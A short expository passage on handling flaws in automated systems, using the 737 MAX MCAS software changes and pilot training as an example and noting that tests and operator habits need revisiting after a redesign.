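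The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake can do and how long each remedy takes. If a design change takes two years, operators need training or restrictions on use in the meantime. For the 737 MAX, regulators required both changes to MCAS and simulator training. The software now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and leaves pilots enough control to counter it.

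Testers need to repeat the prediction tests after a design change, because the change is itself an update to the system. Some old habits will do almost no harm, such as a pilot still disconnecting a redesigned autothrottle before pulling back the levers. But an analyst who still discounted a repaired classifier's night labels would throw away correct ones.
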